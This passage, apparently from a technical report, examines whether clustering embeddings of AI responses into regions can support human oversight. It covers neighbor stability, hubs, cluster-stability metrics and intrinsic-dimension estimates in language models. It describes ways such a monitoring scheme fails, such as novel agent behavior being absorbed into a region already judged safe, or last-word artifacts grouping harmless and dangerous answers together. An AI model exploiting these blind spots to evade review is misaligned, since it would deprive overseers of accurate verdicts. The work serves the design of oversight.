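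The next test is whether an item keeps the same nearest neighbors after a small change. Lopez Fune slightly perturbed synthetic vectors and measured how much of each vector's list of nearest neighbors stayed the same. The overlap fell sharply as the dimension grew. For real behavior, it is more informative to change the item itself than its vector, for example by paraphrasing a response or moving the camera that films a robot. If a response and its paraphrase have mostly different neighbors, the response's region depends on its wording.

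These tests involve no human judgment, so they can't show whether neighbors deserve the same verdict. A person can check this by judging both items in 100 pairs of nearest neighbors and 100 random pairs, shuffled together to hide which pairs are which. Judging all 400 items takes just over half an hour at five seconds each, though long texts need more time. If verdicts match no more often for nearest neighbors than for random pairs, regions built from those neighbors are unlikely to be purer than random groups, however high the contrast. If they match much more often, low contrast is tolerable.

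With 100 pairs of each kind, the difference between the two rates of agreement has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a useless embedding but not to find rare errors. Even if all 100 pairs of neighbors agree, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 3%, so a region of 1,000 responses could contain dozens that deserve a different verdict.

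## Checking that clusters are real

A region can be reliable even when its members' nearest neighbors are not. A small error in the embedding may change which of 100 similar robot poses are nearest to each other, but a verdict on the whole group still holds as long as each pose's nearest neighbor is still in the group. A reliable region therefore only requires items in the same cluster to be closer together than items in different clusters.

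### How separation can grow with dimension

Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger (1998), in *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries*, named this condition pairwise stability. Let $q$ and $x_i$ be random items from cluster $i$, let $x_j$ be a random item from cluster $j$, and let $E$ be the average squared distance within cluster $i$. The two clusters are pairwise stable if, as the dimension grows,

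$$\frac{\lVert x_i-q\rVert^2}{E}\to 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lVert x_j-q\rVert^2}{E}\to\delta>1.$$

Distances within the cluster then concentrate around one value, and distances to the other cluster around a larger one. Bennett and colleagues proved that if a cluster is pairwise stable with every other cluster, an item in it has its nearest neighbor in the same cluster with probability approaching 1.

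Two Gaussian clusters show when this happens. Suppose that both have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates and that their centers are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The average squared distance is $2\sigma^2d$ within a cluster and $2\sigma^2d+\Delta^2$ between the clusters, so the ratio of the two is

$$1+\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2 d}.$$

The clusters are stable if $\Delta^2$ keeps pace with $d$. For example, suppose every coordinate is slightly informative, with the two centers half a standard deviation apart in each. The ratio is then 1.125 in any number of dimensions, which means that items in the other cluster are only about 6% farther away. But the gap between the average squared distances grows like $d$, while their spread grows only like $\sqrt d$. The clusters therefore become easier to tell apart as coordinates are added:

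| Coordinates | Chance that a random item from the same cluster is closer than one from the other cluster | Chance that an item is closer to its own cluster's center than to the other center |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 79% |
| 100 | 75% | 99.4% |
| 768 | 97% | over 99.99999% |

The middle column comes from Vandaele and colleagues' formula for noisy neighbors, with $S=\Delta^2/\sigma^2$. The last column is higher because a center is an average over many items, so their noise cancels out. This is the main reason clusters can still be reliable when noise makes single neighbors unreliable.

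If the added coordinates carry only noise, $\Delta$ stays fixed and the ratio falls toward 1. With centers two standard deviations apart in total, an item from the same cluster is closer than one from the other cluster 63% of the time at 10 coordinates and 52% at 768. Someone who knew both centers could still sort 84% of the items correctly, but a clustering algorithm has to find the centers first.

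Bennett and colleagues tested the theory with a program that searches for nearest neighbors one cluster at a time. On ten synthetic clusters whose centers moved apart as the dimension grew, the first cluster it searched always contained the query's two nearest neighbors, in up to 500 dimensions. When the separation stayed fixed, the program had to search more of the data as the dimension grew. Results on real data fell in between. For 650,000 astronomical objects with 29 measurements each, searching 18% of the data found 95% of the 50 nearest neighbors. In a financial database with 34 measurements, the program had to search more than 40% of the data to find only the two nearest.

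### Items that belong to no cluster

These guarantees assume that the query comes from one of the clusters, and Bennett and colleagues did not analyze other queries. An item outside every cluster has no meaningful nearest cluster. Suppose an agent does something new, and the embedding places it away from all existing clusters in a direction of its own. In a high-dimensional space, that direction is likely to be almost perpendicular to the differences between the existing clusters, so the new item is about equally far from all of them. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, will still assign the item to the closest center, and the item will receive that region's verdict. This is a serious weakness because an overseer most needs to see novel behavior.

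Concentration can help detect such items. In the 768-coordinate example, with $\sigma=1$, the squared distance from an item to its own cluster's center averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. If an outsider's expected position is as far from that center as the other cluster's center is, its squared distance averages 960, almost five standard deviations higher. A program can therefore flag items unusually far from their assigned center. However, real clusters are less regular than Gaussians, and the check fails if the embedding doesn't capture what is new about the behavior.

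Some clustering algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, treat items outside dense areas as noise and leave them unassigned. In *TriTopic*, Egger (2026) found that BERTopic, which uses HDBSCAN to sort documents by topic, left out an average of 18.8% of documents across four collections, and 27.8% in one of them. Egger, who was presenting a rival program that assigns every document, counts this as lost data. For an overseer, the unassigned items are a useful list to judge individually, but at that average rate, 10,000 responses would leave 1,880 to read, which would use up much of the time that regions save.

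### Relevant attributes and shared neighbors

The two-Gaussian example suggests that what matters is how many coordinates carry information about the clusters. Houle, Kriegel and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2010). Most of their data sets had 10,000 points in 100 clusters, and the number of coordinates rose from 10 to 640 in repeated doublings. Within a cluster, the values of a relevant coordinate followed a bell curve with its own mean and width, while the values of an irrelevant one were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

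For each point, Houle and colleagues ranked all the others by their distance from it. They scored each ranking by the chance that a random member of the point's own cluster came ahead of a random outsider. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They also tried a second kind of ranking, based on shared neighbors. If $NN_s(x)$ is the list of the $s$ points nearest to $x$, the shared-neighbor similarity of two points is

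$$\frac{|NN_s(x)\cap NN_s(y)|}{s}.$$

Two points that share 80 of their 100 nearest neighbors have a similarity of 0.8. Two random lists of 100 out of 10,000 points would share one point on average, so even an overlap of 20 is strong evidence that two points belong together. Any single neighbor may be wrong, but individual errors matter less in a long list.

| Series | Attributes relevant to each cluster | Result at 640 attributes |
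|---|---|---|
| All-Relevant | all | excellent rankings with most list lengths |
| Half-Relevant | a random half, chosen separately for each cluster | best with lists about as long as a cluster |
| Cyc-Relevant (1,000 points, 10 clusters) | one in ten, each relevant to only one cluster | best with lists about as long as a cluster |
| 10-Relevant | the same 10 for every cluster | barely separable, with scores below 0.6 |
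| All-Dependent | all, with correlations between attributes | similar to All-Relevant |
| 10-Dependent | the same 10, with correlations between attributes | similar to 10-Relevant |

Relative contrast shrank as attributes were added, even in the All-Relevant series, where the clusters became easier to separate. So low contrast alone doesn't show that clusters are missing. In the 10-Relevant series, 630 noisy attributes obscured the 10 useful ones. A general-purpose text embedding could have the same problem if most of its coordinates reflect topic and style while the overseer is asking about safety.

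Shared neighbors improved the rankings considerably in the All-Relevant series at lower dimensions, where there was more room for improvement. They also separated the classes much better in two collections of handwritten digits. In a third collection, of photographed objects, they added little because ordinary distances already worked well. Houle and colleagues conclude that shared neighbors help if the underlying distance already distinguishes the clusters to some degree. Shared neighbors can't recover information hidden by noise, as the 10-Relevant series shows. The scores measure only rankings, not how well a clustering algorithm would do with the same similarities.

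Houle and colleagues warn against relying on absolute distances, and this warning applies to regions defined as everything within a fixed radius of a judged item. With 768 independent standard normal coordinates, a radius of 37.5 includes about 5% of the data on average, and a radius of 41 includes about 97%. Defining a region by rank, for example as the 100 nearest items, is safer.

### How hubs arise

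Two unrelated items can share neighbors because the same few hubs appear on almost everybody's list. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, studied them by counting, for each point $x$, the number $N_k(x)$ of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbors. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, because every point has $k$ neighbors. What changes with dimension is its skewness,

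$$S_{N_k}=\frac{E\big[(N_k-\mu)^3\big]}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. Skewness is zero if the counts are symmetric around their mean. It is large and positive if a few points have enormous counts and most have small ones.

Hubs arise because some points are slightly closer to the center of the data than others. This gives them no advantage in three dimensions, but in high dimensions all points lie at nearly the same distance from the center and from one another, so being slightly closer to the center puts a point closer to almost every other point. Among 10,000 points drawn from a single Gaussian, a point whose squared distance from the center is two standard deviations below average will, in the limit of many dimensions, appear on about 90 lists of ten nearest neighbors, compared with an average of 10. In Radovanović and colleagues'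 simulations with evenly spread points, the rank correlation between the number of lists a point appeared on and its distance from the center was −0.02 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100.

They then examined 50 real data sets. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ambient dimension and 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. Shuffling each attribute separately, which raises the intrinsic dimension, increased skewness in most cases, from 0.8 to 5.5 in one set of handwritten digits. Cutting the number of coordinates with principal component analysis barely changed skewness until it began to discard real information, so a reduction like the one in CLRVis won't reliably remove hubs.

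### What hubs do to clusters

In clustered data, hubs tend to lie near the centers of their own clusters, which would seem to make them good representatives. Radovanović and colleagues found that they nevertheless cluster badly. They used the silhouette coefficient,

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the closest other cluster. Hubs scored lower than random points because they were unusually close to other clusters, which made $b$ small. Outliers also scored low, but because they were far from their own cluster. An algorithm that links each item to its nearest neighbors may merge two distinct clusters through a hub that both of them list.

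How much harm hubs do depends on whether the clusters match the labels. In their labeled data sets, Radovanović and colleagues counted how often a point and its neighbor had different labels. The share of these mismatches had almost no correlation with skewness or intrinsic dimension (about 0.03 for each), but it correlated strongly (0.85) with how often clusters mixed different labels. The share of mismatches was 4% in a set of handwritten digits and 52% in a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics. In high dimensions, though, the mismatches are concentrated in the hubs, so for an overseer, one misleading example can affect many items at once.

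### Hubs in language models

Nielsen and colleagues measured distance concentration in five language models and found both harmless and harmful hubs. They counted a point as a hub if it appeared on at least 100 lists of ten neighbors.

In next-token prediction, where the nearest neighbors of a text are its most probable next tokens, every model had around 500 hubs, and at least one token was on more than 10,000 of the 50,000 neighbor lists. But these hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often sensible guesses, and they varied with the kind of text. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time on a mixed collection of text, compared with 28% for other tokens. Removing these hubs would make the predictions worse.

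When the researchers compared whole text fragments by Euclidean distance, they found between 26 and 404 harmful hubs per 50,000 fragments, depending on the model and the collection. In the worst case, Pythia on the mixed collection, hubs made up 0.8% of the fragments but filled about 15% of the places on neighbor lists. For OLMo on Wikipedia text, they filled less than 1%. Switching to cosine distance cut Pythia's 404 hubs to 156 but made no difference for OLMo on the same text.

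Nielsen and colleagues recommend hubness reduction for comparisons of this second kind and list about a dozen methods. One, local scaling, divides the distance between two items by how far each typically is from its own neighbors. Hubs usually sit in crowded areas, so local scaling moves them farther from everything else. Another, mutual proximity, treats two items as close only if each is closer to the other than most items are. Radovanović and colleagues added a penalty to the distances of hubs, which made searches more accurate in two text collections.

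Egger links two documents only if each is on the other's list of nearest neighbors, which removes up to 60% of weak links. With lists of ten, a hub that appears on 887 lists keeps at most ten links. Egger's program matched the documents' known categories better than BERTopic did (0.575 against 0.510 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the two programs differ in several other ways, so the mutual links may explain only part of the improvement. All these methods stop a few items from dominating the neighbor lists, but if the original distances are poor, the replacements will be too.

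### Measuring whether a clustering is stable

To find out whether clusters reflect the data or an accident of the algorithm, a tester can repeat the clustering with something changed and compare the results. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison has to use pairs of items. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, $E$ the number expected by chance for clusters of those sizes, and $M$ the average number of pairs that share a cluster in a single run. The adjusted Rand index is

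$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{A-E}{M-E}.$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It has to correct for chance because two random groupings into 100 equal clusters agree on 98% of pairs. Most pairs are in different clusters in both groupings, which counts as agreement. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) uses the same scale but measures how much information one clustering gives about the other.

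The easiest check is to rerun the clustering with a new random seed. Egger reports that standard topic programs often reach an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs, though he gives no breakdown by program or collection. If there are many clusters of similar size and items switch between them independently, this corresponds to about 15% of items changing clusters from one run to the next. In his tests, BERTopic's match with the known categories varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.026, but individual items can change clusters even when the overall score is steady. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) is more favorable to BERTopic, reporting that its topic names stayed reasonably consistent under stress tests. But an overseer's verdict applies to a topic's members, which can change even if its name doesn't.

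In *Moving Past Single Metrics*, Miller and Alexander (2025) ran a broader test on 30,000 short biographies from political Twitter accounts. They used embeddings with 384 coordinates and tried up to 20 clusters. For each number of clusters, they repeated the clustering 100 times with new seeds, 100 times with a random 80% of the biographies, and 100 times with a random 80% of the coordinates. Agreement with the original clustering stayed high under all three changes.

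Miller and Alexander also compared each clustering with the next finer one. The AMI was about 0.7 to 0.8. In all but eight of more than 200 clusters, at least half of the members came from a single coarser cluster, so new clusters formed mostly by splitting old ones. This helps oversight because a person who finds a region too mixed can ask for a finer division without starting again. Miller and Alexander caution that they tested only one data set, one embedding model and one clustering algorithm. Finer divisions can also be less repeatable. In *Clozing the Gap*, a 2026 study of language-model predictions, five runs of k-means on the vocabulary of GPT-2 agreed less as the number of clusters grew, though always far more than expected by chance.

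Changing the embedding model is a harder test because two models may measure similarity differently. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) grouped language-model outputs, such as slogans and stories, into 12 or 15 regions per prompt to measure their variety. Its results held up under two other embedding models. This is encouraging, but overall variety can stay the same even if individual outputs move between regions, so an overseer would need the ARI between different models' clusterings. General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which models to try. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranked 32 models by their agreement with people's own associations, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.62 with the models' ranking on a standard benchmark.

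### Comparing with data that have no clusters

A clustering can be repeatable even if the data contain no gaps. If the data form one long, thin cloud, k-means with two clusters will cut it across the middle in nearly the same place every time. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) makes the point more generally, using simulated documents whose true topics were known. The repeatability of a topic-modeling program's results generally helped indicate the correct number of topics, but how much it helped depended on how the researchers generated the documents and measured similarity.

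One way to check whether clusters are real is to compare their stability with that of clusters the same algorithm finds in artificial data without any real clusters, such as samples from a single Gaussian with the same mean and correlations as the real embeddings. The shuffled copy used to test distances is less suitable here because shuffling destroys the correlations, so the real data could look more stable just because it is elongated. If the real clusters are no more stable than the artificial ones, there is no evidence of natural boundaries, which is a bigger problem for a verdict such as "safe" than for a ranking. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, since real data can differ from a Gaussian without forming clusters.

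An overseer can also compare clusters with random groups to test whether the clusters are informative about something outside the embedding. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) used text embeddings to form groups and measured how well the groups separated different patterns of employment. For every number of groups it tried, from 2 to 10, it compared the result with random groups of the same sizes. The text-based groups always did clearly better than random, but the best text method changed with the number of groups. An overseer could extend the earlier test of human verdicts in the same way, using pairs from the same region instead of nearest neighbors.

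*Neighborhood Stability as a Measure of Nearest Neighbor Searchability* (Vecchiato and Bruch, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require repeated runs. It measures the share of items whose nearest neighbor lies in the same cluster. To judge a data set before clustering it, the paper applies the same measure to neighborhoods, each made up of an item and its closest neighbors. Across collections of images, text embeddings and other data, the neighborhood scores had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.86 with the scores of the clusters that k-means later found. The test uses only the order of distances, so shrinking contrast between distances doesn't affect it directly. It still needs a baseline without clusters, because in a smooth cloud of low intrinsic dimension, most items would be far from any border and share a cluster with their nearest neighbor.

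These scores describe a clustering as a whole, but an overseer also needs to know which items' cluster assignments are unreliable. Egger's program runs its clustering algorithm many times, records how often each pair of documents ends up together, and builds a final clustering from those frequencies. This smooths out differences between seeds, but not errors that every run shares. The same frequencies can identify borderline items. An item that moves between two regions a person has judged safe keeps the same verdict, but a person should individually judge any item that moves between a safe region and an unsafe one.

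## Estimating how many dimensions a representation uses

The best reason to expect region-based oversight to work on language models is that their responses may vary in far fewer directions than their embeddings have coordinates. Beyer and colleagues found that distances between points on a flat plane behave as they do in two dimensions, even when the plane lies in a 100-dimensional space. If embeddings with 4,096 coordinates also lie on a surface with few dimensions, near and far neighbors should stay easy to tell apart. Published estimates of the number of dimensions language models use mostly fall between 5 and 40. These estimates are good evidence that the coordinates are far from independent, but they are not reliable counts of directions, and even 20 dimensions are many more than a person can look at.

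### Defining dimension by counting neighbors

Suppose that items lie evenly along a line. Halving the radius around one of them halves the share of items inside it. On a flat surface, halving the radius leaves a quarter of the items, and in $d$ dimensions it leaves a fraction $2^{-d}$. The pointwise dimension uses this relationship. If $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability that a random item lies within distance $r$ of $x$, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

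$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

When the probability shrinks like $r^d$, its logarithm is close to $d\log r$, so the ratio tends to $d$. The method also works for curved shapes. A bent wire has dimension one even if it twists through all three dimensions of a room, but principal component analysis would give three because it measures variation along straight directions. Mathematicians call a smooth shape of this kind a manifold, and the manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near a manifold of low dimension.

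### Estimating dimension from neighbor distances

Nobody can take this limit with a finite sample, because a small enough ball around an item contains no other items. The usual estimators rely on the distances to an item's nearest neighbors instead. Let $T_i$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbor, and assume that the data are spread evenly out to distance $T_k$. Each of the $k-1$ closer neighbors then has probability $u^d$ of lying within a fraction $u$ of that distance. The log-likelihood of the observed fractions $u_i=T_i/T_k$ is, up to a constant,

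$$(k-1)\log d+(d-1)\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log u_i.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the maximum likelihood estimator, or MLE:

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1)+\log(T_k/T_2)+\dots+\log(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this estimate converges to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows and the neighborhoods shrink. TwoNN ("two nearest neighbors") is the special case $k=2$. It averages the logarithm of $T_2/T_1$ over all items and takes the reciprocal.

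For example, suppose five responses each have their nearest neighbor at distance 10 and their second-nearest at 10.1, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 11.2. The natural logarithms of the five ratios average 0.048, so the TwoNN estimate is 1/0.048, or about 21. If the second neighbors were at 11, 12, 14, 18 and 30, the average would be 0.46 and the estimate about 2.2. A high estimate means the second neighbor is hardly farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions the typical difference is only 3.5%, so small errors in the distances can change the estimate considerably.

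The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE) reduces this sensitivity by looking farther out. It compares the distances to the $(k/2)$-th and $k$-th neighbors, such as the 32nd and 64th. Because the number of neighbors grows like $r^d$, doubling it multiplies the radius by about $2^{1/d}$. A 64th neighbor that is 3.5% farther away than the 32nd therefore suggests 20 dimensions. More precisely, the ratio $\rho$ of the two distances has the density

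$$f(\rho)=\frac{d\,(\rho^d-1)^{k/2-1}}{B(k/2,k/2)\,\rho^{(k-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, and a computer searches for the $d$ that makes all the observed ratios most probable. With $k=2$, this is TwoNN again.

The estimate depends on the neighborhood size $k$. Random noise adds extra directions at short distances, while curvature and uneven density distort the estimate at long ones. Users therefore try several values of $k$ and look for a range where the estimate is stable.

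### Estimates for language models

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer replaces every token's vector with a new one of the same length. Researchers usually estimate the dimension separately for each layer, often from the vector of a text's last token, because only that vector can reflect the whole text.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) estimated the number of dimensions used by representations in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates, but most estimates were between 5 and 37. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) examined six smaller models, using about 1,800 vectors per layer, taken from every token position in Wikipedia passages.

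| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak layer | MLE, peak layer | MLE, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

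The peak estimates are 1% to 4% of the number of coordinates. Models with more than twice as many coordinates had almost the same TwoNN estimates and only slightly higher MLE estimates. This is encouraging because it suggests that larger embeddings need not use proportionally more directions.

### Changes across layers, models and texts

In all six of Mabrok's models, the estimate rises in the early layers, peaks around the middle and then falls. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern most closely, in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They ran five models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on sets of 10,000 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text. GRIDE estimates were on the order of 10 dimensions, for representations with 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the peak began around layer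 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Halving or doubling the neighborhood size barely changed the results.

The peak seems to reflect something the models learn. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the estimates stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. Passages that were close neighbors in the peak layers were often far apart in the input layer, which suggests the peak layers no longer arrange passages by surface features. Simple classifiers that used a layer's vectors to detect grammatical structure, meaning, sentiment or toxicity also started to work well around the peak.

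An overseer who wants to group responses by meaning faces a trade-off, because the layers where meaning becomes available also have the highest estimated dimension. Layers shortly after the peak in dimension may be a reasonable compromise, but the overseer would have to check this against human verdicts.

Model size affects the peak in estimated dimension less as models grow. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, whose vectors have 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 coordinates. The peak rose much more between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the leveling-off continues in larger ones.

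Cheng and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated part of the experiment with 128-token passages, so text length made little difference in the range they tested. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) likewise reports that the dimension stays constant as input length changes. But 128 tokens are only about 100 words, and an agent's record of a day's work can be thousands of times longer. One vector can hold only a limited amount of information from such a record, so a stable estimate might just mean that the vector leaves most of it out.

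Joshi and colleagues found across their 28 models that adding worked examples to a prompt tends to lower the estimate in the final layer. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, accuracy generally rose as the estimate fell. But among models that outperformed the baseline, the correlation between the final layer's estimate and accuracy disappeared, so a low estimate is not a reliable sign of quality.

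Results on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, are less consistent. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN estimates far below the number of coordinates, and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* finds no change in dimension from one reasoning step to the next. But in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded a vector at each token that a model generated while solving school math problems, and the estimated dimension fell in the middle layers instead of rising. They mainly used Qwen3 models, but the model family probably isn't the explanation, because other researchers found the usual peak in a Qwen3 model reading Wikipedia. The use of many positions per text probably isn't either, because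 Mabrok did the same and found a peak. The remaining difference is the text itself, which suggests that an overseer of reasoning models can't rely on estimates from ordinary prose.

The term "intrinsic dimensionality" has an unrelated meaning in work on reasoning, where it describes how hard a task is to learn rather than how many directions a model's responses vary in. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model can learn a task to a given accuracy. For one model and a set of math problems, this number was 5.2 billion when the model had to answer directly and 1.5 million when it wrote short programs to compute the answers.

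### Why the estimates are not true dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer have several objections to reading such estimates as dimensions, one of which is that the estimates are biased. When they sampled 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, TwoNN and MLE both gave values that were too low, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension rose. The formulas assume that data are spread evenly around each point, but in a 50-dimensional ball, 92% of the volume lies within the outer 5% of the radius. Almost every point is therefore near the edge, with empty space on one side, so the number of neighbors grows more slowly with distance than the formulas assume.

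Bias alone doesn't explain the low estimates for language models, though. For 10,000 points with independent standard normal coordinates, TwoNN would estimate about 20 dimensions with 24 coordinates and about 165 with 768. So a model whose 768 coordinates yield an estimate of 20 must have strong structure, even if 20 is not the exact number of directions.

The rise across layers is a more basic problem. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that it never moves two points more than $L$ times as far apart as they were. Most of the components of a neural network have this property. Standard self-attention, the component that combines information from different tokens, has it only when its inputs are bounded. Suppose that a Lipschitz layer sends $x$ to $y=f(x)$. Every item within distance $r$ of $x$ then ends up within $Lr$ of $y$, so if $\nu$ is the distribution of the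 layer's outputs,

$$\nu(B(y,Lr))\ \ge\ \mu(B(x,r)).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log r$, which is negative for small $r$, reverses the inequality. The constant $L$ has no effect in the limit, so the dimension at $y$ is at most the dimension at $x$. A layer can bend or flatten a sheet but can't turn it into a solid block. But the estimates rise in the early layers, in image networks and in the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested. They conclude that the estimates can't be following the true dimension, even with a constant bias.

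This argument is weaker for language models than for image networks. The theorem compares everything that goes into a layer with everything that comes out, but the estimates for language models use only the last token's vector, which also receives information from earlier tokens. If every text in a sample ended with the word "the", the last tokens' input vectors would be identical, apart from their position in the text. After one layer, they would differ according to the preceding words. The true dimension of the last vector can therefore increase, although it can't exceed that of the whole text's representation.

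An estimate can also rise for a good reason while the true dimension stays the same. If 1,000 points are scattered over a ribbon one meter long and a tenth of a millimeter wide, neighboring points are about a millimeter apart, so the ribbon looks like a line and the estimate will be close to one. If a layer then makes the ribbon a thousand times wider, the estimate will be close to two. The ribbon always had two dimensions, but its width was too small compared with the spacing between points to matter until the layer stretched it. An overseer who groups a finite sample needs to know how the representation looks at the spacing of that sample, not in the limit of zero distance.

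The limit is especially unhelpful for text. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many possible prompts, and every prompt that can occur has some positive probability $c$. Any ball around that prompt's vector has probability at least $c$, however small the ball is. As the ball shrinks, the numerator in the definition of dimension stays bounded while the denominator goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that a language model's representations have dimension zero in every layer. This is correct, but we can't learn from it how 10,000 sampled responses are arranged.

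### What the estimates may measure

Schulte and Rügamer looked for properties that change across layers in the same way as the estimates. The number of coordinates stays the same, and the average angle between vectors changes little. But the distances to near and somewhat farther neighbors grow by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushes their ratios toward one. For example, neighbors at distances 10 and 11 give a TwoNN estimate of about 10. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to about 20.

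They found an even closer match with the entropy of the variance. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, this entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy is zero if all the variance lies in one direction and $\log 20$, or about 3, if it is divided equally among 20. Across the layers of language models and image networks, entropy rose and fell much as the estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over straight directions. Their evidence is the similarity between the curves, and they leave a formal explanation to future work.

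Whatever its cause, a dimension estimate describes how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. If the estimate is 20 at the scale of a region, increasing the region's radius by 10% multiplies the number of points it contains by $1.1^{20}$, or almost seven. In two dimensions, the same increase would add only 21%. This sensitivity is another reason not to define regions by a fixed radius.

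### Neighbors that share a last word

The estimates also depend on which texts are in the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took passages from Wikipedia, cut each one off at a noun or a preposition, and recorded that word's vector in the language model Qwen3-8B. Passages ending in nouns had a much higher estimated dimension than passages ending in prepositions in nearly every layer. However, the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and the preposition sample only about 43 prepositions, so this difference doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimate.

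The explanation is that vectors of the same word in different contexts tend to lie closer together than vectors of different words. Suppose that a sample of $N$ texts ends in $n$ different words, with $m=N/n$ texts for each. If same-word vectors always came first, a text's nearest $m-1$ neighbors would all share its last word, and the $m$-th would be the first with another. GRIDE compares the $(k/2)$-th neighbor with the $k$-th, so there are three possible cases:

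| Neighborhood size | $(k/2)$-th neighbor | $k$-th neighbor | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k<m$ | same last word | same last word | how one word's vectors vary with context |
| $m\le k<2m$ | same last word | different last word | a mixture |
| $k\ge 2m$ | different last word | different last word | how the vectors of different words are arranged |

The transition begins at $k=m=N/n$, which means at

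$$n=\frac{N}{k}$$

different words. In a sample of 10,000 texts, this is 625 words for $k=16$ but only about 20 for $k=512$. In the original comparison, with $k=128$, there were fewer than four passages for each noun but over 200 for the average preposition. The noun estimate therefore described how different nouns are arranged, while the preposition estimate mostly described how single prepositions vary with context.

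Osman and colleagues tested the formula by varying the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000 while keeping the sample at 10,000 texts. As the number of nouns increased, the estimates fell until the transition, then rose and leveled off. The change from falling to rising occurred at the predicted point for all six neighborhood sizes, in eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, and also with MLE and other parts of speech. The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the transition, which supports Cheng and colleagues' view that the peak is real. Samples right at the transition also had a sharp peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues regard as an artifact.

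They also measured how often neighbors share a last word. For each text, they checked its $m-1$ nearest neighbors, the largest number that could all share its last word. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of them did. By the final layers, the proportion had fallen to between 20% and 40% in the samples with the largest number of different words, which is still hundreds of times what chance would produce.

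This is a worse problem for an overseer than an inaccurate dimension. If regions come from last-token vectors, a harmless answer and a dangerous one may be neighbors because both end in "water". Such a region could be compact and repeatable but useless for judging safety. An overseer can guard against this by adding the same closing sentence to every response before recording the vector, so that the last word no longer differs. Averaging the vectors of all tokens can also help, though it can hide a difference that affects only a few of them. With either method, the overseer can check the result by counting how many neighbors have the same last word in the original responses and comparing this with random pairs.

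About one English word in 20 is "the", so in an ordinary sample of 10,000 passages cut off at random, about 500 would end in it. The 64 nearest neighbors of such a passage could all end in "the" too, but a passage ending in a rare word must have neighbors with other endings. A single dimension estimate for the whole sample averages over both kinds of neighborhood.

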